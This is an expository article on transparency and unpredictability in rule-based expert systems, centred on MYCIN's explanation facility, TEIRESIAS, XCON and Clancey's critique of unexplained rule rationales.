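# Transparency and unpredictability in large rule-based expert systems

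## What is a rule-based expert system, and why was it expected to be transparent?

An expert system is a computer program that applies a large body of specialised knowledge to a narrow task, such as choosing an antibiotic or checking that the parts of a computer order fit together. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, wrote that the word "expert" implies both specialisation and competence, and that such programs often owe their success to the narrowness of the task. University researchers built the early ones in the 1960s and 1970s, and companies took up the idea in the 1980s. Many of these programs stored their knowledge as if-then rules that a doctor or an engineer could read without learning to program. Their builders expected this to make the programs transparent, because people would be able to inspect the knowledge, follow the program's reasoning, and correct a mistake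 by changing a rule. Part of that expectation held up well, but part became doubtful as rule bases grew.

### Rules, working memory and the inference engine

A rule-based system has three parts. The rule base is the set of rules. Working memory holds the facts about the present case, such as a patient's temperature or which components already have a place in a cabinet. The inference engine is the program that compares the rules with working memory, decides which rules apply and carries them out. Davis and King, in their 1977 survey *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, describe the engine as a loop that selects a rule matching the current facts, executes it, and starts again with the updated facts.

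In a conventional program, one piece of code calls the next in an order the programmer fixes. The rules in a pure rule-based system don't call each other, so a rule can influence the others only by changing working memory, and every rule can react to that change.

Suppose a mail-order firm wants a program that tells its clerks how to pack and send parcels. It starts with three rules:

1. IF the order contains glass, THEN the parcel needs padding.
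2. IF the parcel needs padding, THEN use the large box.
3. IF the parcel has the large box, THEN send it by road.

Forward chaining starts from the known facts. A clerk enters that the order contains glass. Only Rule 1 matches, so the engine fires it (carries out its THEN part), adding to working memory that the parcel needs padding. That fact satisfies Rule 2, which adds that the parcel needs the large box. This satisfies Rule 3, which adds that the parcel goes by road. The engine then stops because no rules are left to fire.

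Backward chaining starts from a question, in this case the clerk's question about how the parcel should travel. The engine looks for a rule whose THEN part settles the route and finds Rule 3, which depends on the box. Working memory contains nothing about a box, so the engine looks for a rule that settles the box and finds Rule 2, which depends on the padding. The padding leads in the same way to Rule 1, which depends on the glass. No rule has a THEN part that settles the glass, so the engine asks the clerk. If the answer is yes, the same three rules fire in the same order and the parcel again goes by road.

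Backward chaining examines only the rules and questions relevant to the goal, which suits a consultation where someone has to type in the answers. Forward chaining derives whatever conclusions the facts support, so it suits tasks like planning how to assemble a machine from a list of parts.

A knowledge engineer turns an expert's knowledge into rules and maintains them. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* credits the term "knowledge engineering" to the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum. Experts turn out to be bad at listing what they know. According to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, the builders of the medical program MYCIN found it useless to ask physicians for all their knowledge at once. They made progress by discussing difficult patients one at a time, pressing for the reason behind each decision, and writing each small inference down as a rule. John McDermott, who built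 the computer configurer XCON, showed the program's output to configuration experts and worked from its mistakes. In *The Formative Years* (1981), he reports that one conversation about an error usually produced several new rules. Rule bases therefore grew case by case, without an overall plan.

### MYCIN and XCON

MYCIN advised physicians on which bacteria were likely to be causing a serious infection and which drugs to give. A Stanford group that included Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan began work on it in 1972. It chained backward, and a consultation usually ran to 50 or 60 questions. According to Buchanan and Shortliffe's *Major Lessons from This Work* (1984), it had 450 rules and about 1,000 further facts in tables. One rule printed in van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* is roughly that if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped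 and anaerobic, then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 for how strongly a rule or the evidence so far supports or opposes a conclusion. Outside specialists who judged MYCIN's recommendations on hard cases disagreed with it no more often than with Stanford's own infectious-disease experts. Even so, MYCIN never went into daily use. The group never tested it on the wards and largely stopped developing its medical knowledge around 1978.

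XCON, originally called R1, configured orders for Digital Equipment Corporation's VAX computers. Customers chose components from a list of several hundred, so most machines Digital sold were one of a kind. For each order, someone had to check that nothing was missing and work out where the 90 or so components would go. McDermott, at Carnegie Mellon University, started work on the problem in December 1978 and had a prototype of about 250 rules by the following April. Digital used the program regularly from January 1980. XCON chained forward, and the course notes *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* describe the specification taking shape in working memory. Bobrow and colleagues report that by 1986 it had about 3,500 rules and configured over 97 percent of VAX-11 orders.

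Most of what follows is based on these two systems, which differ in more than size. They chain in opposite directions, and one weighs evidence while the other builds a design. We therefore can't tell from comparing them alone which of these differences caused a given difficulty.

### What people hoped for from rules

The hope is older than either program. At a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958, John McCarthy proposed the advice taker, a program that would reason from sentences in a formal language. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1958) observed that people instruct machines mostly with sequences of commands, but instruct each other mostly by describing the situation. If a machine could use descriptions, then "its behavior will be improvable merely by making statements to it", and whoever made the statements would need little knowledge of the program or of what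 it already contained. He argued that the meaning of a description depends much less on order than the meaning of a command does, and that its effect depends less on the system's existing state, so people can easily add afterthoughts. He granted that commands run faster.

Buchanan and Shortliffe cite this paper as a statement of their own goal. Their overriding principle was that a program is more flexible when its medical knowledge is kept separate from the procedures that reason with it. They meant each rule to be a piece of knowledge that people could use, understand or modify independently of the others. The knowledge did prove separable from the procedures. The group removed the medical rules from MYCIN, kept the reasoning procedures under the name EMYCIN, and used them to build working systems for other fields, including lung function and structural engineering.

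Readability was the other attraction of rules. The group had first tried to store medical knowledge as a network of labelled links between concepts, but found it hard to transfer even a page or two of a textbook into that form. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* reports that with rules, the project's physicians could examine and criticise the contents without difficulty and locate the source of an error with relative ease. The paper calls this the "transparency of the knowledge base". This is weak evidence about whether outsiders could do the same, because it is the builders' recollection and concerns physicians who had supplied the rules. The group later said it had not published MYCIN's rules for doctors and students partly because they were "not readable as text".

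The fixed format also let other parts of the program read the rules. MYCIN could translate a rule into English and display it, which is how its WHY and HOW commands answered a physician's questions about the reasoning. However, the group could not fit the procedure for selecting drugs into rules and at first wrote it as ordinary code, so MYCIN could not yet justify its choice of drugs the way it justified its diagnoses.

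Davis and King argue that a programmer can add a rule to a pure system without editing the rest, because no rule calls another. They suggest that many systems would even go on behaving reasonably as rules were deleted, whereas deleting an arbitrary procedure from a conventional program will generally cripple it. Digital needed a program that was easy to extend. It had already failed three times to automate configuration by conventional means, partly, in the judgment of Bobrow and colleagues, because programmers found it hard to understand how the pieces of those programs interacted and hard to change them. Early experience with rules was encouraging, and in 1981 McDermott reported that XCON had gained two capabilities nobody had planned for, with virtually no change to the existing rules.

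### Readable, traceable, predictable

These hopes conflate three properties that a system can have separately. Readability means a person can understand one rule. Traceability means a person can follow one conclusion back to the rules that produced it, using a trace, which is a record of which rules the engine tried and which it fired in one run. Predictability means a person can say beforehand what the whole system will do.

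With three rules, the packing program has all of these. Now the firm notices that it is wasting large boxes on small orders, and somebody adds a rule, leaving the others alone as the method allows:

4. IF the order weighs less than one kilogram, THEN use the small box.

Suppose working memory records only one box per parcel, so a new choice replaces the old one, and the engine fires each rule at most once. A customer orders a single wine glass weighing 300 grams. Rule 1 and Rule 4 both match at the start, and the outcome depends on when the engine fires Rule 4.

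| When Rule 4 fires | Box | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Before Rule 2 | Large | By road |
| Between Rule 2 and Rule 3 | Small | None |
| After Rule 3 | Small | By road |

In the last case the parcel travels by road in a small box, although the only rule about road transport is for large boxes. Every rule is still readable, and after a run the trace will show which rules fired, in order, to produce the result. But nobody can predict the result from the four rules alone, because it depends on conflict resolution, the procedure that picks one rule when several are satisfied at once. In this program that procedure is in the engine, outside the rule base. A person who knew the procedure could work through this case on paper, but with thousands of rules the practical way to find out the result is to run the program.

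McCarthy claimed independence from order for descriptions, but "use the small box" is a command. It changes the state of the system, so its effect depends on what has happened before. MYCIN was closer to what McCarthy had in mind. Most of its rules contributed evidence for or against a conclusion, and the engine consulted all the rules relevant to a question without stopping at the first success, so the experts did not have to worry about the order of the rules they supplied. In a configurer, by contrast, each placement limits later ones, because once a component occupies a slot, no other component can use it.

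Davis and King described the problem before XCON existed. They used the name "visibility of behavior flow" for how easily a person can understand a system's overall behaviour by watching it or reading its rules, and they thought rule-based systems generally did badly on it. Their example is a system by Donald Waterman that adds two single-digit numbers. The conventional version is a short loop. The rule version needs five rules, some of which test for marker symbols that exist only to keep a rule from firing at the wrong moment, and after adding 4 and 2 it has written seven new rules into its own rule base. Davis and King acknowledge that the comparison is a little unfair, because the rule version also stores its results for later use. But that does not affect their diagnosis, which is that a person reading such a system has to keep the entire contents of working memory in mind and scan the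 entire rule set at every step.

Davis and King saw this as the drawback of a valuable feature: a rule base sets out the program's knowledge of its subject, but obscures its behaviour. Conventional code often buries that knowledge in procedures, though it makes clear what the program will do next. They expected backward chaining to be the easiest to follow, because it resembles one way in which people reason, and forward chaining with an elaborate conflict resolution procedure to be harder. MYCIN uses the former and XCON the latter.

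The MYCIN group does not seem to have promised predictability. Its early list of what physicians would require of an advice program includes explanations of the advice and knowledge that is easy to modify, but not the ability to predict what the program will do. This may matter little to a physician with one patient, who can read the explanation and reject the advice. But a knowledge engineer who changes a rule will affect cases that have not come up yet, and there is no trace to read for those cases.

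## How did MYCIN explain its conclusions?

MYCIN's explanations started as a debugging aid. In backward chaining, the engine asks a question because some rule needs the answer, and Shortliffe wanted to see which rule while he was debugging the program. He added a command, RULE, that displayed it in LISP, the group's programming language. At the weekly research meetings, people pointed out that an English version would help justify the question to a physician, so the group wrote a translator. When the first journal article on MYCIN appeared in 1973, users could get only one English rule at a time as an explanation. Members of the group later wrote in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that they could not recall when transparency had first become an aim.

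Around the same time, Anthony Gorry of MIT published an essay that influenced them greatly. His group had written a program that advised on acute kidney failure using decision analysis, a technique for choosing among actions by weighing the likelihood and value of their outcomes. The program made good decisions, but Gorry thought the technique was useful only once somebody had reduced the problem to a small, well-defined choice. He argued that if experts were to use and improve a program directly, it had to give its reasons in terms a physician could understand. It had to identify the steps of a deduction and the facts behind them, so that experts could correct any errors, and it had to let people easily find out what knowledge it held on a subject. The RULE command made a single rule readable, but this fell well short of what Gorry wanted, which the previous section called traceability.

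Explanation then became a major focus of the project for two years. Randall Davis, whose doctoral research grew out of this work, turned the RULE command into WHY, which a physician could repeat to follow the reasoning upwards, and added HOW to follow it downwards. Carli Scott expanded a program that Shortliffe had begun for answering typed questions, with help from William Clancey. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) described the finished system.

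### From LISP to English

The explanation program had to take rules apart, which was fairly easy because all of MYCIN's rules used a library of 60 primitives, each of which performs one test or action. Under Rule 009, for example, if an organism is gram-negative and a coccus (round), there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. The first condition is written in the program as (SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG). SAME tests whether a property has a particular value, CNTXT stands for the organism the program is considering, GRAM is the property and GRAMNEG is the value. The program stored a sentence template for SAME and English phrases to fill its blanks. Filling them in gives "the gram stain of the organism is gramneg".

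The program also used templates to identify each item's role. The template for CONCLUDE, the primitive for drawing conclusions, had five slots: the object, the property, the value, the certainty of the rule's conditions, and the certainty factor of the rule itself. To find every rule that could identify *Neisseria*, the program took its stored list of rules that conclude something about identity and kept those with *Neisseria* in the value slot.

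Describing the primitives took less work than describing each rule separately, since a new rule made from existing primitives needed no description of its own. The English explanations also came from the same code that the engine executed, so changing a rule changed its explanation too.

Scott and colleagues wrote a set of routines called specialists, each able to answer one type of question. They built the necessary information about how the engine worked into each specialist and did not try to have the explanation program read the engine's code. An explanation of why the engine had skipped a rule therefore depended on how well the programmers had described the engine.

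### The history tree

To answer questions about a particular patient, the program also needed a record of what the engine had done. Davis describes his approach in the chapter *Explanation* (1980). He first chose the smallest operation he wanted to be able to explain, the use of a single rule, and then added code to the engine to record every attempt to use one. Backward chaining gave these records the structure a physician needed to follow them, because the engine was always working on a goal that served some higher goal.

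The result was the history tree. Each node contains a goal, such as identifying an organism, and records the question the engine asked the physician, the rules it tried, whether each succeeded, and why any failed. Goals that arose from those rules appear as branches below the node. Part of one published tree looks like this, with each indented goal serving a goal above it.

| Goal | Question asked | Rules tried |
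|---|---|---|
| Identity of the organism | Question 7 | Rule 009 (failed), Rule 003 (succeeded), others |
| — Its gram stain | Question 11 | None exist |
| — Its category (bacterial family) | None | Rule 037 (succeeded), others |
| — — Whether the infection is hospital-acquired | Question 15 | None exist |

The physician can type WHY to move up this tree or HOW to move down it. In the consultation that Scott and colleagues print, the physician types WHY when MYCIN asks, as question 15, whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital. Because WHY could mean several things, the program first restates the question as it has interpreted it, which is why it is important to know this. It then gives the goal one level up, to determine the organism's category, and displays Rule 037, which connects that goal to the question.

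The display shows which of the rule's conditions the program has already established and which it still has to check. The program has established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped, and facultative, meaning that it can grow with or without oxygen. The remaining condition is that the patient did not acquire the infection in hospital. If that holds, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family that includes *E. coli*, and much weaker evidence (0.1) that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

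The physician types WHY again, now asking why the category matters. The program moves up another level and displays Rule 003, which uses the category to identify the organism. One of the rule's conditions, that the blood culture came from a sterile source, is already true. If the organism also responds to oxygen in the same way as at least one member of the family, the rule gives strongly suggestive evidence (0.9) for each member that matches.

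Next the physician questions one of the facts. The program has numbered every line, so the physician can type HOW 1.3 to ask how it concluded that the organism is facultative. The answer is that Rule 027 gave evidence of 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic, and the program accepted the stronger. The physician can ask the same about the gram stain with HOW 1.1. That fact came from the physician, not a rule, so the program prints "You said so" and the number of the question the physician had answered.

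The physician has used four short commands to go from a puzzling question up to the purpose of the consultation and back down to a laboratory result. Someone who knew that the stain was unreliable, or who thought 0.8 was too strong for Rule 037, could see exactly which step of the reasoning that doubt affected.

### A record of the computation

MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands explained its reasoning by reporting the rules the engine actually used. When WHY displayed Rule 037, the engine was trying to apply that rule at that moment, and it had asked its question to fill in the missing condition shown on the screen. When HOW named Rule 027, the engine had used that rule earlier and recorded doing so. A different program could take a finished diagnosis and compose a plausible medical argument for it, whether or not the argument had anything to do with how the diagnosis was reached.

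Davis ranked accuracy above every other aim, including comprehensibility. He describes resisting the temptation to "dress things up just a bit" where MYCIN's behaviour was unimpressive or hard to follow, because a tool for finding mistakes was no use if it concealed them. He even left visible some operations that made sense only to a programmer. A physician could uncover these by typing WHY during the first eight or nine questions of a consultation, which looked like all the others but came from a start-up routine with some non-standard mechanisms.

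The guarantee did not cover everything the program displayed. In another of Davis's examples, HOW lists a rule the engine has used, a rule it is using now, and a third that it "will" try later. No record of the third could exist yet, so the explanation program simulated the engine to work out what it would do next. The record also included the certainty factors but did not include the medical grounds for each rule, and this gap became the starting point of Clancey's later critique.

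Playing back a record of a program's steps makes a good explanation only if the steps mean something to the listener. Davis gave the example of a chess program. Reporting that it picked the best move would explain very little, while listing the operations on the machine's registers would be accurate but useless. MYCIN's rules had a useful level of detail between these two, because physicians had written them in their own terms. Davis doubted that the method would work for mainly numerical programs. He could not imagine what useful explanation an ordinary physician might get from a diagnostic program in the middle of a calculation based on Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating probabilities. He also thought that nobody could add such explanations to a finished system, because the need for them restricted how the system could reason. Rules made explanation much easier, but backward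 chaining also helped, as did the fact that experts in the subject already reasoned in steps of about that size.

### Asking questions in English

The WHY and HOW commands dealt with the line of reasoning in progress. Users could put other questions to the question answerer in typed English, either during a consultation or after MYCIN had printed its advice. Shortliffe decided early on not to attempt real language understanding. Kenneth Colby, whose program PARRY held typed conversations by matching patterns of words, persuaded him that simple methods would be enough in a field with such a specialised vocabulary.

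To answer a question, the program first used a dictionary of about 1,400 words to replace each word with a standard synonym. It then compared the result with about 50 patterns to identify the type of question. It also looked for words associated with particular properties, such as "throat", which indicated the site of a culture. The specialist routine for that type of question then searched the rule base or the history tree and filled in the blanks of a prepared answer.

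Users could ask about MYCIN's general knowledge, such as which sites in the body are not sterile or how the program determines that an organism is a contaminant. They could also ask about the current case. When a user asked how MYCIN had concluded that an organism was *E. coli*, the program listed the rules that had contributed and the running certainty after each: 0.47 after Rule 021, 0.55 after Rule 084 and 0.74 after Rule 003. It also showed that the physician had suggested *E. coli*, with a certainty of 0.3, in answer to question 9.

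Physicians also wanted to know why the program had not reached some other conclusion, which the history tree alone could not explain. It recorded the rules that had succeeded or failed but, as *Major Lessons from This Work* explains, not those the engine had never tried. The specialist therefore retrieved every rule that could have produced the missing conclusion, then compared each one with the facts of the case and with information its programmers had supplied about why the engine might skip a rule.

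In one example, a user asks why MYCIN ruled out *Streptococcus*. MYCIN identifies Rule 033 as the only rule that could have led to that identification and offers to explain why the rule did not succeed. One of the rule's conditions is that the organism is round. MYCIN had already determined that this was false, and it skips any rule with a condition it has found to be false, so it never tried Rule 033. The user then asks why the organism can't be round, and MYCIN answers that it had concluded with certainty that the organism is a rod, which excludes every other shape.

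MYCIN also skipped rules that would have made its reasoning circular. When a user asked why it had not used Rule 112, MYCIN could print the whole loop. To find the organism's identity, it had followed a series of rules that led to one requiring the organism's category, and Rule 112 would have used the identity to find the category.

These answers were still based closely on the actual rules and facts, but they were reconstructions. If the programmers had misunderstood how the engine chose rules, a WHY NOT answer could have been wrong even with a perfect history tree.

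Even when MYCIN could provide all the information for an explanation, users sometimes had to ask several questions and piece it together themselves. In one example, a user asks whether MYCIN found out about a patient's blood count. It did not, because only Rule 109 required the count. That rule helps determine whether an organism is a contaminant, which MYCIN never needed to establish. To find out why, the user has to ask again and choose another rule from a list of six. That rule failed because MYCIN had not concluded that a certain species of *Corynebacterium* might be present.

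MYCIN's explanation system worked best for knowledge written as rules. When Sharon Bennett, a clinical pharmacist, joined the project and helped extend MYCIN to adjusting drug doses, some of the calculations were too mathematical for rules and needed special code. By then the group considered explanation so necessary that it adapted this code to provide explanations too.

### Finding and repairing a faulty rule

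Gorry wanted experts to be able to correct a program as well as question it. Davis built TEIRESIAS to let them do this without a programmer. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) includes a session from December 1975 in which a physician's role is to challenge MYCIN with a case and fix whatever goes wrong.

MYCIN has concluded that a patient with a bloodstream infection probably has *E. coli* or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert says that *Pseudomonas* should not be on the list and that *Klebsiella* and *Proteus* should. TEIRESIAS offers to guide the search for the error and begins with *Pseudomonas*.

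TEIRESIAS displays the rule responsible, Rule 184, which gives weak evidence (0.3) for *Pseudomonas* if the organism is a gram-negative, facultative rod whose category is unknown. The expert confirms that the rule is correct but says it should not have applied here, because MYCIN should have classified the organism as Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS then displays the two rules that might have established this category and marks the condition that failed in each. One of them, Rule 050, applies only to infections acquired in hospital, and this patient's infection was not. The expert judges both rules correct and agrees that neither should have succeeded, so the only remaining explanation is that a rule is missing.

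By this point the expert only has to give TEIRESIAS a rule that concludes Enterobacteriaceae and applies to this patient, rather than answer a vague question about what MYCIN ought to know. The expert types one in English: if the infection is a primary infection of the bloodstream and the culture comes from a normally sterile site, there is evidence (0.8) for Enterobacteriaceae. The first translation is poor, turning two conditions into four, so the expert edits it.

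TEIRESIAS then compares the new rule with a statistical summary of existing rules about category. Most rules that mention the site and type of infection also mention how the organism entered the body, so TEIRESIAS proposes adding the condition that the organism entered through the gut. The expert accepts. After prompting the expert for a short written reason for the change, TEIRESIAS adds the rule as Rule 383 and reruns the case. The list is now *E. coli*, *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*.

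One new rule fixed three errors. Once MYCIN could infer the category, Rule 184 no longer applied, and another rule that had previously failed now used the category to conclude *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*. This example shows the promise of a rule base, since the expert traced a wrong answer to its cause and corrected it by stating a medical rule.

It is a demonstration, however, under fairly favorable conditions. Davis created the fault himself by deleting a rule from a working rule base, and he also acted as the expert. A correct repair therefore existed, and the person looking for it understood the system completely. Davis also designed TEIRESIAS on the assumption that the engine was sound and any fault lay in the rules. At each step, the program relied on the expert to judge whether a rule was right.

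TEIRESIAS chose the value in the condition about the gut because it was true of this patient, which ensured that the new rule would fire. Davis acknowledges that the right condition might be more general. A rule written to repair one case can easily be too narrow, or simply wrong, for the next one, and rerunning the original case won't reveal it. TEIRESIAS made past mistakes traceable, but the effect of a repair was still hard to predict. Davis writes that even for a single consultation, it was so rarely possible to compute the effect of adding one rule that simply running the program again took less work in the long run.

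TEIRESIAS prompted users to give a reason for each change because, over the years, the project's experts had occasionally looked "in astonishment" at a long-standing rule that seemed to make very little sense. They could read the rule but couldn't tell why anyone had written it.

The approach had little success in replacing knowledge engineers. Buchanan and Shortliffe thought such tools could probably suffice in very simple fields. In more complex ones, they found that experts had less time to spend, and the project continued to rely on knowledge engineers. Explanations still helped the people building the system, including experts, find errors.

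### What physicians asked for

The group assumed early on that physicians would not take advice from a program they couldn't question, but tested this only after work on MYCIN's medical knowledge had largely stopped. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, surveyed 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had registered for a Stanford tutorial on medical computing in August 1980. The other 61 were Stanford faculty and affiliated local physicians who answered a questionnaire mailed to 149.

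One part of the questionnaire listed 15 things that a consultation program should be able to do. Respondents marked how much they agreed with each on a five-point scale, which the researchers scored from −2 to +2, and explanation ranked highest.

| What the program should do | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| Be portable and flexible enough to use at any time and place | 1.14 |
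| Display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| Never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

Answers to this part varied little by speciality or experience with computers, or between academics and private practitioners. Half of those at the tutorial filled in the questionnaire again afterwards. They had become more demanding, with the average across all 15 items rising from 0.44 to 0.72, but the items' order of importance did not change.

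Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave dogmatic advice, even if its diagnoses were impressively accurate. The ratings in their survey don't fully support this. The two items on accuracy were about whether a program should *never* be wrong, and a physician who disagrees may just be realistic. Teach and Shortliffe did not ask whether a program should be as accurate as a good specialist, or have physicians choose between a more accurate program without explanations and a less accurate one with them. Although the survey is good evidence that these physicians wanted explanations, it is weak evidence that they wanted them more than accuracy.

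The sample was also local and partly self-selected. More than half the respondents had signed up for a course on medical computing, and most of those who received the questionnaire by post did not return it. Teach and Shortliffe warn in a footnote that they cannot generalise with certainty to physicians across the country. That caution seems safer than the claim in their recommendations that there is no reason to expect very different results from a national survey.

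Forty-six percent of the respondents had no experience with computers, so they were rating a kind of program they had never used. The survey did not examine whether explanations would lead physicians to follow good advice more often or to notice bad advice. MYCIN never went into daily use, so the group had no evidence on this from practice either.

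## What did MYCIN's explanations leave out?

William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in January 1975, and in April he wrote an essay titled "Why is the Tetracycline rule so difficult to understand?" The rule kept MYCIN from prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to young children. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalled that he knew what all the words meant but couldn't understand why the rule was correct. The WHY and HOW commands didn't help, because they could only report which rules MYCIN was using. The missing reasons became hard to ignore when Clancey tried to teach medical students from the same rules.

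### A tutor built on MYCIN's rules

The group had assumed that students would learn by running MYCIN and asking it questions. Clancey (1979) called this inefficient in *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring*, because a student would have to question the program exhaustively to discover every line of reasoning it had considered, and MYCIN had no model of what the student already knew. In his tutor, GUIDON, the student plays the consultant, asks for facts about a patient whose case MYCIN has already solved, and suggests which organisms are causing the infection. GUIDON compares the student's questions and conclusions with MYCIN's and comments on the differences.

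In one session, a student asks how the patient's burns are relevant. GUIDON answers that they support the conclusion that *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* may be present, and cites Rule 578. The answer is accurate, but the student learns only that the experts connect burns with *Pseudomonas*. Clancey therefore added supporting material to the rules. For Rule 578, this included a paragraph explaining that the surface of a severe burn is sterile at first, that gram-negative bacteria dominate it by the third day, and that by the fifth day they have invaded the tissue well beneath it. MYCIN's engine could diagnose patients without using this paragraph.

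In 1979 Clancey thought that systems like MYCIN were a good basis for a tutor but not sufficient on their own. He was blunter in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982), where he described it as "completely surprising" how little MYCIN's explanation facility could accomplish for a student. Clancey had built the tutor himself, and he based this judgment on a close study of the rules, not on measurements of what students learned. In 1993 he wrote that, with hindsight, he would have started by giving MYCIN itself to medical students and challenging them to find cases that defeated it.

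### The tetracycline rule

The 1982 report appeared in a journal the next year and then, in edited form, in the MYCIN group's book. In the book version, Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, returned to the rule that had puzzled him. It states that if the patient is less than eight years old, MYCIN should not prescribe tetracycline. The reasoning behind it has several steps:

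1. In a young child, tetracycline accumulates in the growing bones.
2. This permanently blackens the teeth.
3. Blackened teeth are an undesirable change to the body.
4. A doctor should therefore avoid the drug.

The rule contains only the two ends of this chain, the child's age and the prohibition. MYCIN worked without the steps between them because they are the same for every child, so the engine had nothing to test.

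A physician may need to know the reasoning behind a rule, however. One who knows that the danger of tetracycline is discoloured teeth can decide to break the rule when the infection might kill the child and the drug could stop it. The rule alone doesn't show whether it protects the child's life or appearance. Clancey also describes a fungal meningitis that people normally caught by travelling to California's San Joaquin Valley. It once appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area because unusual winds had carried the organism there. A specialist could explain those cases by knowing how the disease spreads, but MYCIN's rules did not contain that knowledge.

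When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they consciously took. MYCIN's rules were collected by asking experts how they solve cases, which was therefore unlikely to bring out the reasons behind the rules too, so the knowledge engineers had not simply forgotten to write those reasons down.

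Deciding how much of the reasoning an explanation should include is also hard. The account of tetracycline could go on to the chemistry of how the drug binds to bone, and each further step would raise another question. Most people are satisfied once they hear that the drug can blacken teeth, because they already understand why that is undesirable. Some rules need hardly any justification. If a rule concludes that a male patient is not pregnant, it is enough to say that this is a fact about the world. Clancey thought the difficulty lay mainly in rules that depend on a causal process.

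Clancey considered writing the missing steps as additional rules, but many steps in an infection, such as the route an organism took through the body, are things a physician infers from the diagnosis and cannot check beforehand. A program that tried to establish each step before making a diagnosis would often need evidence that nobody could supply. Short associations between symptoms and organisms are efficient for solving cases, but a learner needs the longer causal account.

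### Conditions that control the questions

Even the conditions that a rule contains can mislead a reader. Rule 535 has five conditions and connects alcoholism with two bacteria that cause meningitis, *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) and *E. coli* (0.2). Clancey and Letsinger analyzed a version of the rule in *NEOMYCIN* (1981) to show what each condition was for.

| Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The infection is meningitis | Settles the general diagnosis before the program considers particular bacteria |
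| Only circumstantial evidence is available | Leaves cases with laboratory evidence to a companion rule, which gives alcoholism less weight |
| The meningitis is bacterial | Narrows the diagnosis one step further |
| The patient is older than 17 | Prevents the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic |
| The patient is an alcoholic | Provides the medical evidence |

The medical reason for the rule is that alcoholics tend to breathe in their own secretions, which carry organisms from the mouth to the lungs. The age condition is not part of that reasoning. Someone added it so that MYCIN would not ask whether a child is an alcoholic.

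If MYCIN asked whether a 40-year-old patient was an alcoholic and the physician typed WHY, MYCIN's usual format would list the first four conditions as already established, then state that if the patient is also an alcoholic, there is evidence for the two bacteria. A reader could easily conclude that alcoholism predisposes only adults to this infection. That reading would be reasonable, because age does matter medically in the tetracycline rule. The two age conditions look the same, and MYCIN had no way to mark the difference.

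The age condition can also affect the diagnosis. Rule 535 cannot fire for a 16-year-old who drinks heavily, although nothing in the causal explanation depends on being 17. Clancey pointed out that the link between age and alcoholism is not definitional and suggested giving it a certainty factor.

A consultation that Clancey prints contains a similar mixture. MYCIN asks whether the patient is a compromised host, someone with weakened defences against infection. When the physician types WHY, MYCIN displays a rule that a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed. A second WHY produces a rule that a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received corticosteroids. Only the third WHY produces the medical reason, that corticosteroids make certain bacteria more likely. MYCIN displays all three rules in the same form, but the first two are there to save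 questions, since a "no" to the broad question makes the narrower ones unnecessary. Medically, the causation runs the other way, because steroids suppress the immune system.

### The order of conditions and rules

The order of conditions in a MYCIN rule could determine how a consultation went, even though the order of conditions joined by AND makes no difference in logic. One rule tests whether the patient has had surgery and then whether the patient has had neurosurgery. If those conditions were reversed, the rule would support the same conclusions, but the program could ask about neurosurgery before finding out whether the patient had ever had an operation.

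Rule 092, the top rule in every consultation, depends on order even more. Its conditions require the program to gather information about the patient's cultures, determine whether the organisms in them need treatment, and consider which other organisms the drugs should cover. If all this succeeds, the program works out the best therapy. Clancey observed that this is a procedure written as a rule. He traced the order in which the engine settled its goals and found a sensible plan: establish that there is an infection, then determine its kind, then identify the organisms. MYCIN followed this plan but contained no statement of it for the explanation program to display.

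When several rules bore on the same goal, MYCIN tried them in numerical order, which reflected when people had added them rather than any such plan. During one consultation, it asked in turn about neurosurgery, crowded living conditions, alcoholism, whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, two other illnesses, removal of the spleen and burns. Alcoholism came up before steroids because rule 535 came before rule 543.

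MYCIN could not explain its strategy for two reasons. The order of conditions often had a good rationale, but the people who wrote the rules had not recorded it. The order of the rules had no medical rationale. An ideal explanation program could recover the rationale for the order of conditions, but it could only report that the order of the rules was accidental.

All this made the rules hard to maintain as well as hard to teach. Clancey reported in 1982 that people who had not written the rules found them difficult to modify. He also described how the meaning of a term could drift as people added rules. For example, the goal of deciding whether a culture was "significant" came to cover both evidence of infection and freedom from contamination. MYCIN could still perform correctly with such a vague term, but the next person to work on the rules would find it harder to know what a rule about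 significance meant.

### What the group conceded

Davis noted as early as 1976 that MYCIN lacked justifications for its rules and knowledge about planning. By 1984 Buchanan and Shortliffe largely accepted Clancey's diagnosis. They write in *Major Lessons from This Work* that the group had originally assumed, wrongly, that a rule base good enough for solving problems would also be good enough for teaching.

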